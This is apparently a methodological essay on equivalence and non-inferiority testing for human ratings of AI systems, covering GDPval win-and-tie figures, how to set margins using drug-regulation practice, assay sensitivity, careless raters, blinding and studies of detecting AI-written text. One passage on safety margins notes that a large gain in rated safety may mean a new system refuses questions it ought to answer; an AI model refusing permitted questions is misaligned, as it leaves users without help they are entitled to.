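| Model | Clear wins | Ties | Losses | Wins or ties | Net win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 3.3% | 61.2% | 38.8% | −25.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 49.8% | 21.1% | 29.1% | 70.9% | +20.7 |
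| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60.0% | 14.1% | 25.9% | 74.1% | +34.1 |

The "wins or ties" figure rose by 32 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Thinking, and more than half of that increase came from extra ties. The two GPT-5.2 models have similar scores on this measure, 70.9% and 74.1%, but their net win rates differ by 13 points. OpenAI also lists a "no ties" score without defining it. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, this score is 61.0%. Excluding ties would give 63.1%, and counting each tie as half a win would give 60.4%. The published score is closer to the half-win calculation for all three models, so it may come from experts who had to choose a winner.

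The announcement says that GPT-5.2 Thinking performs "at or above a human expert level" and cites the 70.9%. The net win rate is better evidence because it shows that experts preferred the model's work considerably more often than the professional's. If the evaluation again used 220 tasks, and all the comparisons on each task counted as only one independent vote, the 95% interval for the net win rate would still be about +9 to +32 points.

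Later models have higher combined rates of wins and ties. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 would have fewer wins than losses against the professionals only if more than 69.8% of its comparisons were ties. That is over three times the highest share of ties in the table, so GPT-5.5 is almost certainly well ahead. The threshold for Gemini 3.1 Pro is 34.6%, so it is less certain that this model is ahead. GPT-5.5 Pro scores lower than GPT-5.5, at 82.3%, but this does not show that it is worse, since it may have more clear wins.

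Other organisations count ties differently. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, shows the win rate by default and offers wins plus ties as an alternative. The win rate alone has the opposite bias, because it counts ties as failures. If two equally good systems tied 58% of the time, each would win only 21% of the time. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value that AI produces per unit of energy, counts a win or a tie as a success but uses an AI judge instead of human experts. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* includes models released as recently as November 2026, but it ranks them by Elo, a rating system from chess, rather than by their share of wins or ties against professionals.

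A "wins or ties" figure directly measures only how often an expert judged the model's work to be at least as good as one professional's version. This is useful to someone deciding whether to give such a task to a model, but it depends on who is judging. Agreement between two experts was 71%, counting a tie against a win or a loss as half an agreement. Voting at random in GPT-5's overall proportions of wins, ties and losses would have produced about 53%.

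The figure also counts all losses equally. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review a sample of GPT-5's losses, 23% of the ratings favoured the model's version. The experts most often judged the model's work acceptable but not as good as the professional's. They judged it bad or catastrophic in about 29% of the ratings, including roughly 3% where they judged it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong if someone had used it.

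## Choosing the margin

An equivalence test rules out only differences at least as large as the margin, so its result is only as meaningful as the margin. If the margin is wide enough, almost any two systems will pass.

Stylianou and colleagues tested their two audio models for equivalence with a margin of 0.25 points on the 5-point scale. The smaller model had averaged 0.115 points more than GPT-4o mini, with a standard error of 0.069. The 90% confidence interval was therefore 0.002 to 0.229, and the models passed. The same ratings lead to a different conclusion if the margin is slightly narrower:

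| Margin, in points | Larger TOST p-value | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | below 0.001 | Equivalent |
| 0.25 | 0.025 | Equivalent |
| 0.20 | 0.11 | Equivalence not shown |
| 0.10 | 0.59 | Equivalence not shown |

With a margin of 0.20, as in the Swiss study of AI-generated news, the equivalence test fails because the smaller model may be better by more than the margin. The smaller model is very unlikely to be worse, since it would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of only 0.05 (p = 0.008).

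Stylianou and colleagues defend 0.25 by comparing it with a common rule of thumb, half a standard deviation of the ratings, which they put at 0.44. That rule is lenient, so a margin below it can still be too wide. The average difference would be 0.25 if listeners rated one model one point higher on a quarter of the requests and equally on the rest. Stylianou and colleagues do not discuss whether that difference would matter to listeners.

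The result at the 0.25 margin is also fragile. The analysis allowed for harsh listeners and difficult requests, but not for listeners who favour one of the models. Its standard error of 0.069 is what 330 independent pairs of ratings would give. If listeners' preferences for one model raised it to 0.083, the interval would extend past 0.25.

### Ways to justify a margin

A margin can be based on the smallest difference that users notice or act on. The company from the worked example could give groups of users versions of its system with known gaps in average rating, and record the smallest gap at which people rephrase their questions more often or stop using the worse version. Setting the margin below that gap ties the margin to users' behavior. But this method misses flaws that users don't see, such as a wrong dose in a fluent answer. A small drop in the average can also hide larger drops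 in some responses. If one response in ten becomes a full point worse, the average falls by only 0.10, but the people who receive those responses may well notice.

Medical researchers call the smallest change that patients care about the minimal clinically important difference. The European Medicines Agency distinguishes the margin from this figure and expects a clinically irrelevant difference to be smaller than it. One reason to be cautious about using the figure as a margin is that it usually describes a change in one patient, while a margin applies to an average, and some patients can lose more than the average.

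A margin is easier to judge in counts of events than in rating points. In *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, ten clinicians each reviewed 80 patient encounters without knowing whether the listed diagnoses and orders came from one of two models or from the decisions actually made in the clinic. They marked items they disagreed with and items that were missing, and the researchers set an equivalence margin of one such item per encounter. A doctor can form a view on whether one more disagreement per visit is tolerable, though the answer depends on the baseline. If the clinic's decisions drew one disagreement per encounter, a model could draw nearly twice as many and still fall within the margin.

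The company could instead work out how large a loss in rating would make the new system a bad choice. If the new system saves $100,000 a year, and each drop of 0.1 points costs $40,000 in cancelled subscriptions, the company breaks even at a loss of 0.25 points. This calculation addresses the decision directly, as Lindley recommended for drug trials, but companies rarely know what a rating point is worth. The company may also keep the savings while its users bear the loss. A loss near the break-even point still matters, so "the saving outweighs the loss" would describe the result better than "equivalent".

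Drug regulators disagree about whether other advantages can justify a wider margin. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), allows one if, for example, the new drug has fewer serious side effects. The European Medicines Agency's draft does not accept assumed advantages as a reason to plan a trial with a wider margin, and advises the drug's maker to demonstrate them as a separate result. For AI systems, the European approach would separate the claim that a model is cheaper from the claim that it is as good.

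Many researchers use a conventional margin, such as 0.2 standard deviations, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed as a benchmark for a small effect. This works on any scale, requires no research on users, and makes it harder to pick a convenient number. But the standard deviation measures how much ratings vary, which need not be related to how much a difference matters, so if careless rating doubles the standard deviation, the margin doubles too.

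The analyst also has to decide which standard deviation to use. The audio study's figure of 0.88 appears to leave out variation between listeners and between requests, and including both gives about 1.15. A margin of one fifth of the standard deviation is therefore 0.18 or 0.23. The interval ends at 0.229, so the models fail with the smaller margin and barely pass with the larger one.

Disagreement between raters is another possible yardstick, but it can make the margin too wide. Disagreement largely cancels out over many ratings, while a true average loss remains however many people rate the responses. A loss of 0.3 points can therefore matter even if two qualified people typically differ by 0.8 on the same response. A margin of 0.8 would allow the new system to score a full point lower on nearly eight prompts in ten.

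Differences between human professionals are a poor guide to the margin for a similar reason. The two human translations in Microsoft's 2018 study differed by 6.4 points out of 100. Combo-6 trailed the better one by 2.8 points on text originally written in Chinese, a deficit that would have fallen within a margin of 6.4 points.

Finally, researchers can choose the smallest margin their sample can support. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, did this in a study of topic models, which summarise a collection of documents as lists of related words. People rated how closely the words in each list were related, on a 3-point scale, or tried to spot a word that did not belong. The researchers wanted to know how often one model won on automatic scores when people saw no meaningful difference, so they had to define "meaningful". They simulated studies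 of equally good models and took the smallest margin at which a non-inferiority test would succeed at least 90% of the time. The resulting margins were 0.11 points for the ratings and 5 percentage points for spotting the odd word.

The method is transparent and keeps researchers from setting a test that their study will probably fail. But it allows wider margins for smaller samples. By the same rule, the company's margin would be 0.59 points with 25 prompts, 0.29 with 100 and 0.15 with 400, although its users' needs would not change. The European Medicines Agency calls it bad practice to define "an arbitrary achievable margin" when a trial of feasible size cannot rule out a relevant difference. It recommends acknowledging that the trial cannot support the claim. Hoyle and colleagues were evaluating automatic scores and were not claiming that two products were equally good. They also expressed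 their margin as about 2.5 incoherent lists out of 50, which gives readers some basis for judging it that the sample size alone does not.

### How US drug regulators set a margin

The FDA's method is for trials in which a placebo would be unethical because an effective treatment already exists. The trial compares the new drug with that treatment, called the control. If the control prevents two deaths per 100 patients, a new drug that passes with a margin of three deaths per 100 could be worse than no treatment. The margin therefore cannot exceed the control's benefit.

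Analysts estimate the control's benefit over placebo from earlier trials. To be cautious, they usually take the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, which the FDA calls M1. They then decide how much of that benefit patients could acceptably lose. This smaller amount, M2, becomes the margin.

In pooled trials of streptokinase, a clot-dissolving drug for heart attacks, mortality was 2.6 percentage points lower than with placebo, and the lower end of the confidence interval was 2.1 points. The FDA required a newer drug, reteplase, to keep at least half of that 2.1-point benefit, which made the margin 1.05 points. A trial comparing the two drugs ruled out an increase in mortality of that size with reteplase, and the FDA approved it.

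M1 is applied more strictly than M2. If a trial cannot rule out a loss of M1, it provides no assurance that the new drug works at all. M2 is a matter of judgement, so the FDA may accept a trial that rules out a loss of 52% even though the plan required it to rule out a loss of 50%.

EFSPI (2025), a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, criticised that judgement in its comments on the FDA's 2010 draft, calling the choice of fraction subjective and often poorly understood. It wanted the FDA to require only M1 as proof that a drug works. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that the final version did not redefine M2. The FDA also acknowledges that practical limits influence the fraction. It says large heart trials seldom require a drug to keep more than half the benefit, because a stricter requirement would need too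 many patients.

The European Medicines Agency adds that a fraction is not a clinical justification in itself. If a treatment is very effective, losing half of its benefit could do great harm.

### A weaker model in place of the placebo

The company could apply the same method with a weaker model in place of the placebo. Suppose an earlier blinded study found the old system 0.60 points better than the weaker model, with a standard error of 0.10. The 95% interval is about 0.40 to 0.80, so M1 is 0.40. If the new system must keep at least half of M1, the margin is 0.20.

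The FDA also uses a 95% interval for the new comparison. For the company's 100 prompts, that interval was −0.30 to +0.10. It excludes a loss of 0.40, which suggests that the new system is still better than the weaker model. But it includes losses greater than 0.20, so it does not show that the new system keeps half of the old one's advantage. With 400 prompts and the same observed difference of −0.10, the lower end would be −0.198, just within the 0.20 limit.

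The result depends heavily on the choice of weaker model. If the company picks one that scores 2 points below the old system, half the advantage is 1 point, and a much worse replacement could pass. A more defensible choice is whatever users would otherwise have, such as a free model.

The method also assumes that the old system's advantage is as large now as it was in the earlier study. Drug regulators call this the constancy assumption, and a change of raters, prompts or rating form could break it. In an example adapted from the FDA's guidance, the old system fails on 60% of a hard set of prompts and the weaker model fails on 80%. Ignoring uncertainty, M1 is 20 percentage points, and a margin of half that is 10. On an easier set, the failure rates might be 15% and 20%. The ratio is the same, but the advantage is only 5 points, so a margin of 10 could accept a system that is worse than the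 weaker model. When deaths after heart attacks became less common, the FDA switched from differences to ratios for later clot-dissolving drugs.

AI researchers can usually avoid this assumption by including the weaker model in the new study, so that the same raters measure its disadvantage on the same prompts. The European Medicines Agency considers a three-arm trial, with the new drug, the control and a placebo, scientifically ideal but often hard to justify ethically. Asking people to rate a weaker model's answers rarely raises that problem.

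Even then, the calculation assumes that every rating point represents the same amount of benefit. Half of a 0.40-point advantage may not be half of the additional help users received, whereas half of a reduction in deaths is half as many lives saved.

### A margin borrowed from clinical trials

Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues (2026), in *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics*, justify their margin by comparing it with those of medical trials. They tested whether Resemble AI's automatic detector of AI-generated speech was equally accurate for different topics and speakers, using 10,240 recordings, half of them real and half cloned. They used a margin of 2 percentage points with 99% intervals, which they describe as stricter than the standards of three large clinical trials, which had margins of 3.5, 8 and 12 points with 90% or 95% intervals. The study involved no human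 ratings, but a rating study could use the same argument.

The comparison with antibiotic trials does not show that 2 points is a small difference for a detector. The FDA explains that those trials commonly use margins of 10 to 15 points because antibiotics tend to have large benefits over no treatment. The detector was wrong 1.7% of the time, so the 2-point margin was larger than its entire error rate. It could make no errors for one group and err 1.9% of the time for another, and still be within the margin.

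The observed differences were smaller than that but not trivial. The error rate was 2.1% for men and 1.3% for women, and 2.3% for speakers from western states and 1.3% for speakers from eastern states. The 99% intervals for both differences exclude zero, yet the paper calls the differences negligible and concludes that the detector "does not favor or penalize any demographic group". The data support only the claim that accuracy differed by less than 2 points. Even that claim is less certain than it appears, because the intervals treat recordings as independent although some speakers appear in more than one.

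Müller and colleagues also argue that a 2-point margin is demanding because random halves of some smaller subsets failed the test. This shows only that 1,280 recordings per group are barely enough for that margin. A margin for the ratio of error rates would suit a fairness question better. With a limit of 1.25, for example, the comparisons by sex and region would both fail, since the observed ratios were about 1.6 and 1.8.

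### Language models compared with clinicians

*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin et al., 2025) compared Google's medical system AMIE with 21 primary care physicians. Patient actors played each of 100 three-visit scenarios twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with a physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. Specialist physicians assessed the results. AMIE was non-inferior in its overall management of patients and scored higher for the precision of its treatments and tests. But the abstract does not give the margin, so its readers cannot tell how much worse than the physicians AMIE could have done and still counted as non-inferior.

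The way researchers record answers can also change the result. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage* compared a ChatGPT model with two intensive care specialists at predicting which patients would develop a dangerous complication after a brain bleed. The study checked predictions against outcomes and did not use blinded ratings. In the prespecified analysis, the model was non-inferior in all three phases. But the model gave probabilities, while the specialists chose among four categories. When the researchers reduced the model's answers to the same four categories, they could no longer show non-inferiority in the first phase.

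A margin set in advance helps only if the researchers test against it. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) compared 292 pairs of hospital summaries, one written by a physician and the other by GPT-4o. Two blinded clinicians rated the summaries for completeness, correctness and conciseness, with total scores from 3 to 15. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat a difference of less than 2 points as equivalence. But they called overall quality "comparable" because an ordinary test found no significant difference (p = 0.34), and they reported no equivalence test.

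Both reviewers trusted the physician's summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI summary in 85.3%, a loss of 10.2 percentage points. Even under the least favourable assumption about how the two sets of answers overlap, the 95% interval for this loss is about 5 to 15 points. A hospital that could accept a loss of up to 5 points would have to conclude that the AI summaries were worse by more than its margin.

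### Why the margin must come before the data

An analyst who has seen the interval can always find a margin wide enough to contain it. The company's 90% interval of −0.265 to +0.065 fails with a margin of 0.25 but passes with 0.27, and someone could probably find an argument for 0.27. If analysts choose margins this way, every study can end in a claim of equivalence, and the 5% limit on false claims no longer holds. The European Medicines Agency strongly discourages setting or changing a margin afterwards, because it is hard to convince others that the data did not influence the choice.

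Researchers can prevent this doubt by publishing the margin before they collect data. The protocol for *A prospective single-masked, non-inferiority, parallel-group randomized controlled trial* does so for a chatbot that helps patients prepare for a colonoscopy. It sets non-inferiority margins of 1.1 points on a bowel cleanliness scale and 10 percentage points in a second comparison, with a one-sided significance level of 2.5%. A protocol for a rating study should also specify the rating question, the method of analysis and the reason for the margin, since changing any of these can change the conclusion.

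Stylianou and colleagues call their margin predefined, but they describe running the equivalence test after the non-significant result. They mention no registration that would show when they chose 0.25. Readers can still apply their own margin to the published interval if they would have chosen the same margin without seeing the result.

### Drift across versions

A margin that is reasonable for one update can permit a large loss over several. Suppose the company tests each version only against the previous one, with a margin of 0.2 points. If each of five new versions is worse than its predecessor by almost 0.2, the fifth is almost one point worse than the original.

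Five successive versions with losses that close to the margin would rarely all pass, but five with smaller losses often would. With 1,000 prompts and a standard deviation of 1.0, a version that is truly 0.10 worse than the one before passes about 94% of the time. Five such versions in a row would all pass in roughly 70% of cases, leaving users with a system half a point worse than the original.

The remedy is to compare each version with a fixed reference as well. Compared with the original, the third version would already be 0.30 points worse and would almost never pass. The FDA similarly wants the control to be a drug with a well-defined effect, ideally one that earlier trials have compared with placebo. The company can store the original's responses and have new raters judge them alongside the new version's, so it does not need to keep the original system running. It should still test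 each new version against the current one, since a system can match the original and be clearly worse than the one people use now.

### A tighter margin for safety

The FDA's guidance on non-inferiority does not cover safety comparisons. The European Medicines Agency's draft does, and it bases the margin on the largest acceptable increase in risk. A safety comparison often needs a narrower margin for losses than for gains, because a more harmful system can cause irreversible damage. If raters judge the safety of medical advice, for instance, the margins might be 0.10 points for a loss and 0.40 for a gain.

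The narrower limit requires more data. If the systems are equal and the standard deviation is 1.0, ruling out a loss of 0.10 with 80% power takes about 620 prompts, compared with 99 for a loss of 0.25. The upper limit can still be useful, because a large gain in rated safety may mean that the new system refuses questions it should answer. The average rating can stay within both limits even if a few responses become dangerous, so the frequency of rare harms needs a separate margin.

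## Whether the raters and the rating form could have shown a difference

A well-chosen margin protects users only if the ratings reflect the differences that matter to users. If raters click without reading, or if the questions on the form are about something else, a much worse system can get the same average score as a good one. An equivalence test on those scores will probably wrongly support equivalence, and a larger sample makes this error more likely.

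### Assay sensitivity

Drug regulators call a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective one its assay sensitivity. The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the US edition of the international guideline ICH E10, explains why some claims depend on it more than others. Without assay sensitivity, researchers will fail to show that a drug beats a placebo, which errs on the side of caution. But they may conclude that a new drug is no worse than an existing one even though the new drug does nothing, because two treatments also look alike when neither worked in the trial.

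A significant difference between two treatments is itself evidence that the trial could detect a difference, but a null result or a successful equivalence test provides no such evidence.

The guideline distinguishes faults that add noise from faults that shrink the difference. Poor measurement technique adds noise, which widens the confidence interval and makes equivalence harder to show. If patients do not take their drug, or would have recovered anyway, the difference shrinks and equivalence becomes easier to show. Careless raters can both add noise and shrink the difference.

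Suppose attentive raters would score the company's new system 0.30 points below the old one, which is outside the margin of 0.25. The company uses 400 prompts with a different rater for each, and the paired differences from attentive raters have a standard deviation of 1.0. The results depend on what the other raters do:

| Raters | Average difference | Standard deviation | Chance of a significant difference | Chance of showing equivalence |
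|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attentive | −0.30 | 1.00 | over 99% | 0.4% |
| Half choose scores at random | −0.15 | 1.59 | 47% | 35% |
| Half give both responses the same score | −0.15 | 0.72 | 99% | 87% |

In both of the careless groups, half the raters contribute nothing to the difference, so the average difference in scores falls from 0.30 to 0.15. Random answers widen the interval, which makes equivalence harder to show, but identical scores narrow it, and the equivalence test then passes 87% of the time. A larger sample does not help, since with 2,000 prompts the study with random answers would show equivalence about 88% of the time. The usual 5% limit on false claims still holds for the average difference in these raters' scores, but the company wants to know the difference in quality.

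Attentive raters can produce the same result if the scale can't separate good responses from better ones (a ceiling effect). Suppose the new system is one point worse on 30% of prompts, but half of those prompts are so easy that both responses earn a 5. The average difference again falls to 0.15. The guideline describes a similar problem in trials whose patients tend to improve without treatment, so the drug can add little further improvement.

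Researchers also have less reason to prevent these faults when they hope to find equivalence. They still benefit from reducing noise, but they gain nothing from removing a fault that hides differences. Researchers who hope to find a difference have a strong incentive to recruit careful raters and choose demanding prompts.

Under the FDA guideline, researchers can support a claim of assay sensitivity by showing both that earlier trials of the same design regularly detected the existing drug's effect and that the new trial was run well. For depression, anxiety and several other conditions, the evidence from earlier trials is often inadequate, because effective drugs frequently fail to beat a placebo. The counterpart in AI evaluation would be a series of earlier studies, with the same form and similar raters, in which better models reliably scored higher. Such a record goes out of date as models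 improve and their faults become harder to see.

A difference on one question also does not show that another question could have detected one. In the Swiss study of AI-generated news, readers' willingness to continue reading differed clearly between groups, but their quality ratings did not. The first result shows that these readers did not answer everything at random. But the study included no badly written article, so it does not show that they would have given one lower quality ratings.

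### A translation form that missed deliberate incoherence

Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, tested whether Error Span Annotation, a rating form common in WMT's evaluations, could register a fault they had created on purpose. Raters see the whole document but judge it one segment (a sentence or paragraph) at a time. They mark each error as major or minor and score the segment from 0 to 100. The document's score is the average of its segment scores. The method assumes that raters will lower a segment's score when it does not fit with the rest of the document.

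The researchers took 23 English documents from WMT's 2025 test set (news, social media and fiction), along with Korean translations by nine AI systems and one human translator. They presented the translations as isolated segments, as coherent documents from a single source, and as mixed documents with each segment from a randomly chosen source. Korean verbs mark the level of politeness at the end of a sentence, so mixing is easy to notice. In one mixed document, three consecutive sentences used the plain, formal polite and informal polite styles in turn.

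Ten professional translators, all native speakers of Korean, made 18,420 judgements without knowing that some documents were mixed. The comparison of coherent and mixed documents came out as follows:

| Measure | Coherent | Mixed | Paired difference, coherent minus mixed | 90% interval | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of 100 | 86.11 | 86.93 | −1.00 | −2.05 to +0.04 | 3 |
| Errors marked per segment | 2.31 | 2.37 | −0.15 | −0.25 to −0.05 | 0.5 |

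(The paired differences use a matched subset of the judgements, so they do not equal the gaps between the averages.)

The scores passed the equivalence test, and this result did not depend on the 3-point margin. The mixed documents scored slightly higher, and the upper end of the interval is +0.04, so the data fit poorly with incoherence lowering scores by even a tenth of a point.

Kim and colleagues report that the translators marked no additional errors in mixed documents, but the count was about 0.15 errors per segment higher. This difference is significant (p ≈ 0.01) and is well inside the margin. The form may therefore have picked up a little of the incoherence. However, the extra marks did not cluster at the joins between segments, where the style changed. About 50% of marks fell in the first or last fifth of a segment in both kinds of document.

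A separate check showed that people could perceive the fault. Three researchers compared 102 pairs of passages. Both passages in a pair covered the same six segments, but one came from a single source and the other from a mix of sources. Without knowing how the passages had been made, the researchers chose the one that read like the work of a single consistent translator. They picked the single-source passage in 89 pairs, or 87.3% (95% interval 79.4% to 92.4%).

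Kim and colleagues conclude that the form is at fault because it gives raters no place to record a judgement about the document as a whole. This is plausible, since when one sentence is plain and the next is formal, neither is wrong by itself, and a rater who has to score them separately may mark down neither. But the translators were instructed to mark inconsistencies in terminology, politeness and logical flow, and to lower the segment's score for them. The people who recognised the coherent passages were not the ten translators, and they compared two passages side by side and knew from the question what to look for. The translators may have seen the inconsistency but had no good way to record it, or they may have missed it while working through the segments.

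Some evidence suggests the translators did respond to the surrounding text. On average, they spent 76 seconds on an isolated segment, 61 on a segment in a coherent document and 56 on one in a mixed document. Scores for isolated segments explained 52% of the variation in scores for mixed documents, but only 20% of the variation for coherent ones. The researchers infer that the translators used the context when it was coherent and otherwise judged each segment by itself.

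The study covers one language pair and one rating form. Two works of fiction account for 44.6% of the judgements, and agreement between translators was low (Krippendorff's alpha was below 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement). Mixing sources creates inconsistent style and terminology, but it does not create other faults that span sentences, such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong person. Kim and colleagues did not test subtler kinds of incoherence or forms with an explicit category for such errors.

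The result still limits what similar evaluations can claim, because two translation systems that tie on this form may be equally good sentence by sentence while one is much less consistent across a document. The professionals who judged Microsoft's system in 2018 did find a difference between whole documents, but they chose between complete translations.

### How results depend on the raters

Different people can reach opposite results with the same texts. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked 780 untrained online workers to judge whether short stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or a language model. Each worker read five texts. Those given texts from GPT-2 were right 57.9% of the time, and those given texts from its successor, GPT-3, were right 49.9% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

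Low power does not explain the GPT-3 result. The published test for GPT-2 implies a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points. A similar standard error for GPT-3 would give a 95% interval extending only about 2.4 points on either side of the estimate, so these workers, with these instructions, were close to chance. The GPT-2 texts were a weak positive control, meaning a comparison with a known difference, and they showed that workers doing this task could detect at least some machine-written text.

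The workers' explanations suggest why they failed. They commented on form, such as spelling and style, almost twice as often as on content, although GPT-3 wrote fluently. Many underestimated what a machine could write, and about two thirds of their answers were "human". Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of short training on new workers. Three practice texts with explanations worked best and doubled the share of comments about content, but accuracy rose only to 55%, and the gain was not significant for any single type of text.

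Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, found that experience made a much larger difference. Nine freelancers read the same 60 articles, half of them from American publications and half by GPT-4o with the same headlines. Four rarely or never used language models for writing, and five used them often:

| Raters | AI articles identified | Human articles wrongly called AI | Average confidence, out of 5 |
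|---|---|---|---|
| Four with little experience | 56.7% | about 52% | 4.03 |
| Five frequent users | 92.7% | about 4% | 4.39 |

A study with only the first group of raters would have found accuracy of about 52%, which does not differ significantly from chance, while one with only the second group would have found about 94%. The inexperienced raters were nearly as confident as the others, so asking raters how sure they were would not have revealed the problem.

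The frequent users then judged four more sets, which included articles by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro and articles that the researchers had altered to avoid detection. A majority vote of the five was wrong on only one of 300 articles. Individual raters were less reliable. One caught between 87% and 100% of the AI articles in the first three sets, but only 16.7% of those by o1-pro and none of those that o1-pro had written to seem more human. This rater had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used both.

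Nine people are too few to show how common such skill is, and all of the models date from 2024. The researchers recruited four of the frequent users because their backgrounds resembled that of the best performer in an initial group of five. All four did well, which supports the link with experience. The collapse in one rater's accuracy shows that researchers need to check raters' skills on outputs from current models.

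The choice of raters depends on the claim. Inexperienced readers can test a claim about what inexperienced readers notice, but a claim that nobody can tell two systems apart needs the most capable raters the researchers can find. If the faults could harm users who do not notice them, as with wrong medical advice, the raters must be able to recognise them. Raters may also miss manipulation or flattery, which the next section covers.

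### What blinding can and cannot prevent

Raters can still guess which system wrote a response when the names are hidden, because length, formatting and favourite phrases can reveal the source. The frequent users in the study by Russell and colleagues mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations. If raters recognise the AI's responses and mark them down because they dislike AI, the evaluation can produce a null result even when those responses are better.

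Researchers can check for this problem by asking raters to guess the source. Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, did so for CaBot, an AI system that explains its reasoning about difficult medical cases in the style of the expert discussions in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. CaBot receives two published discussions as models of style, and its instructions discourage bullet points and concluding sections. Five physicians read pairs of discussions, one by CaBot and one by the journal's expert, and guessed which was which.

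The physicians labelled 16 of 62 texts correctly, or 26%, with a 95% interval of 17% to 38%. Guessing would give about 50%, which the interval excludes, so the physicians apparently perceived a difference and attached the labels the wrong way round. Buckley and colleagues, however, conclude that physicians could not distinguish the two sources. One rater found "human speech patterns" in a text by CaBot and AI speech patterns in the text by a physician.

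The published interval was calculated as if all 62 texts were independent, although labelling one text in a pair as AI implies that the other is human. Counting each pair once gives 8 correct out of 31, which is still significantly below one half (p ≈ 0.01). Only five physicians took part, so one or two with a consistent but mistaken idea of AI style could have produced much of this result.

On a subset of the cases, the physicians rated CaBot's discussions higher than the experts' on all four measures, including overall quality and the justification of each diagnosis. If they believed that people had written CaBot's texts, that belief may have raised the scores, as a "human" label did in the study of empathic advice described earlier. Or they may have thought CaBot's texts were better and therefore assumed that a person had written them. Their guesses about authorship are not enough on their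 own to distinguish these explanations.

Perfect blinding stops raters from deliberately favouring one system, but they can still be biased towards giving both similar scores. The FDA guideline warns of this bias in trials that compare two active drugs. The doctors know that every patient is receiving a real treatment, so they may count borderline cases as successes, which reduces the measured difference between the drugs. Similarly, raters who expect two capable AI systems may give a 4 to any response that looks reasonable. Blinding therefore protects claims of superiority more than claims of equivalence.

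### Checks to build into a study

The most direct check is to add a third set of responses known to be worse, like the placebo group in a three-arm drug trial. The FDA guideline recommends that design because, if the existing drug beats the placebo, we know the trial can detect an effective drug.

The company could take the third set from the weaker model described in the section on margins, which an earlier study placed 0.60 points below the old system. Suppose half of the new study's raters give every response to a prompt the same score, as in the last row of the first table. The weaker model will then appear only about 0.30 points worse than the old system, which should alert the company that its study shows about half of the true difference. The new system's 90% interval of about −0.21 to −0.09 would pass the equivalence test, but doubling it as a rough correction gives −0.42 to −0.18,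 which would not pass. The correction holds only if the raters' inattention shrinks both gaps equally, and it leaves out the uncertainty in both estimates of the weaker model's gap.

Detecting a gap of 0.60 takes only about 22 prompts, but measuring it precisely takes more. With 22 prompts, the 95% interval extends about 0.42 points in either direction, and with 100 prompts about 0.20. Including the weaker responses also helps if the company tells raters that some responses are poor, because raters then have less reason to assume that everything deserves a 4.

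The planted fault should resemble the fault researchers want to rule out. If raters catch a nonsensical response, that shows only that they were paying attention. To support a claim that a new system gives no more subtly wrong medical advice than the old one, the study needs to include some subtly wrong advice. Similarly, the drug guideline says that a trial meant to show that a drug does not cause a particular harm should ordinarily include a treatment that does. The fault should also be about as large as the margin, since a study can detect a gap of 2 points and still miss one of 0.25.

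Attention checks test individual raters. Fazlija and colleagues combined several such checks with an equivalence test in their study of altered images. Volunteers first had to pass a test for colour blindness, because many of the alterations changed colours. They then had to identify the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. The researchers had edited these pictures by hand, so the check did not favour any of the methods under study.

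Those who passed rated 50 original and 50 altered pictures, mixed with six attention checks. Three checks were badly corrupted pictures, which an attentive person would rate as modified, and three contained written instructions to choose a particular answer. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two of the six. Of the 599 people invited across six experiments, 346 remained. In the first experiment, 17 of 128 failed the colour test, although all had reported normal colour vision. The researchers suspect that some people who failed this test were not paying attention.

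None of the six methods of altering images came close to passing the equivalence test. Even the least noticeable one left altered pictures 1.1 points below originals on a scale from −2 to +2, more than five times the tolerance. With gaps this large, the screening of raters hardly affects the conclusion. It would matter much more if a method had passed, because readers would then want to know whether the raters had looked carefully. The screening would be only partial evidence of that, because the researchers removed the hardest pairs from the comprehension check, so passing it shows that a person can spot fairly plain edits.

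Exclusion rules can also introduce bias. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that future studies might exclude people who give the same answer 11 or more times in a row. But if an alteration were invisible, all 100 pictures would look normal to attentive raters, who might well give the same answer that many times. Removing these raters would make equivalence harder to show. Rules based on separate check items avoid this problem, provided the researchers set the rules before seeing the ratings.

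Training and supervision help, but they cannot make up for an unsuitable rating form. The translators in the study by Kim and colleagues passed a qualification step, attended an introductory session and spent a week on practice material with individual feedback, and the researchers monitored their attention daily. Even so, the scores the translators gave to mixed documents did not fall.

A question about the suspected difference can detect it when a general score does not, as the choice between coherent and mixed passages did. Kim and colleagues left such a question off the translators' form because they wanted to test the form as evaluators normally use it. A company worried, for example, that its new system contradicts itself in long conversations should ask about contradictions directly. It should also keep the general question, because a direct question prompts raters to search for a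 fault that users might never notice. A difference on the direct question therefore shows that the fault is visible, but not how much it matters.

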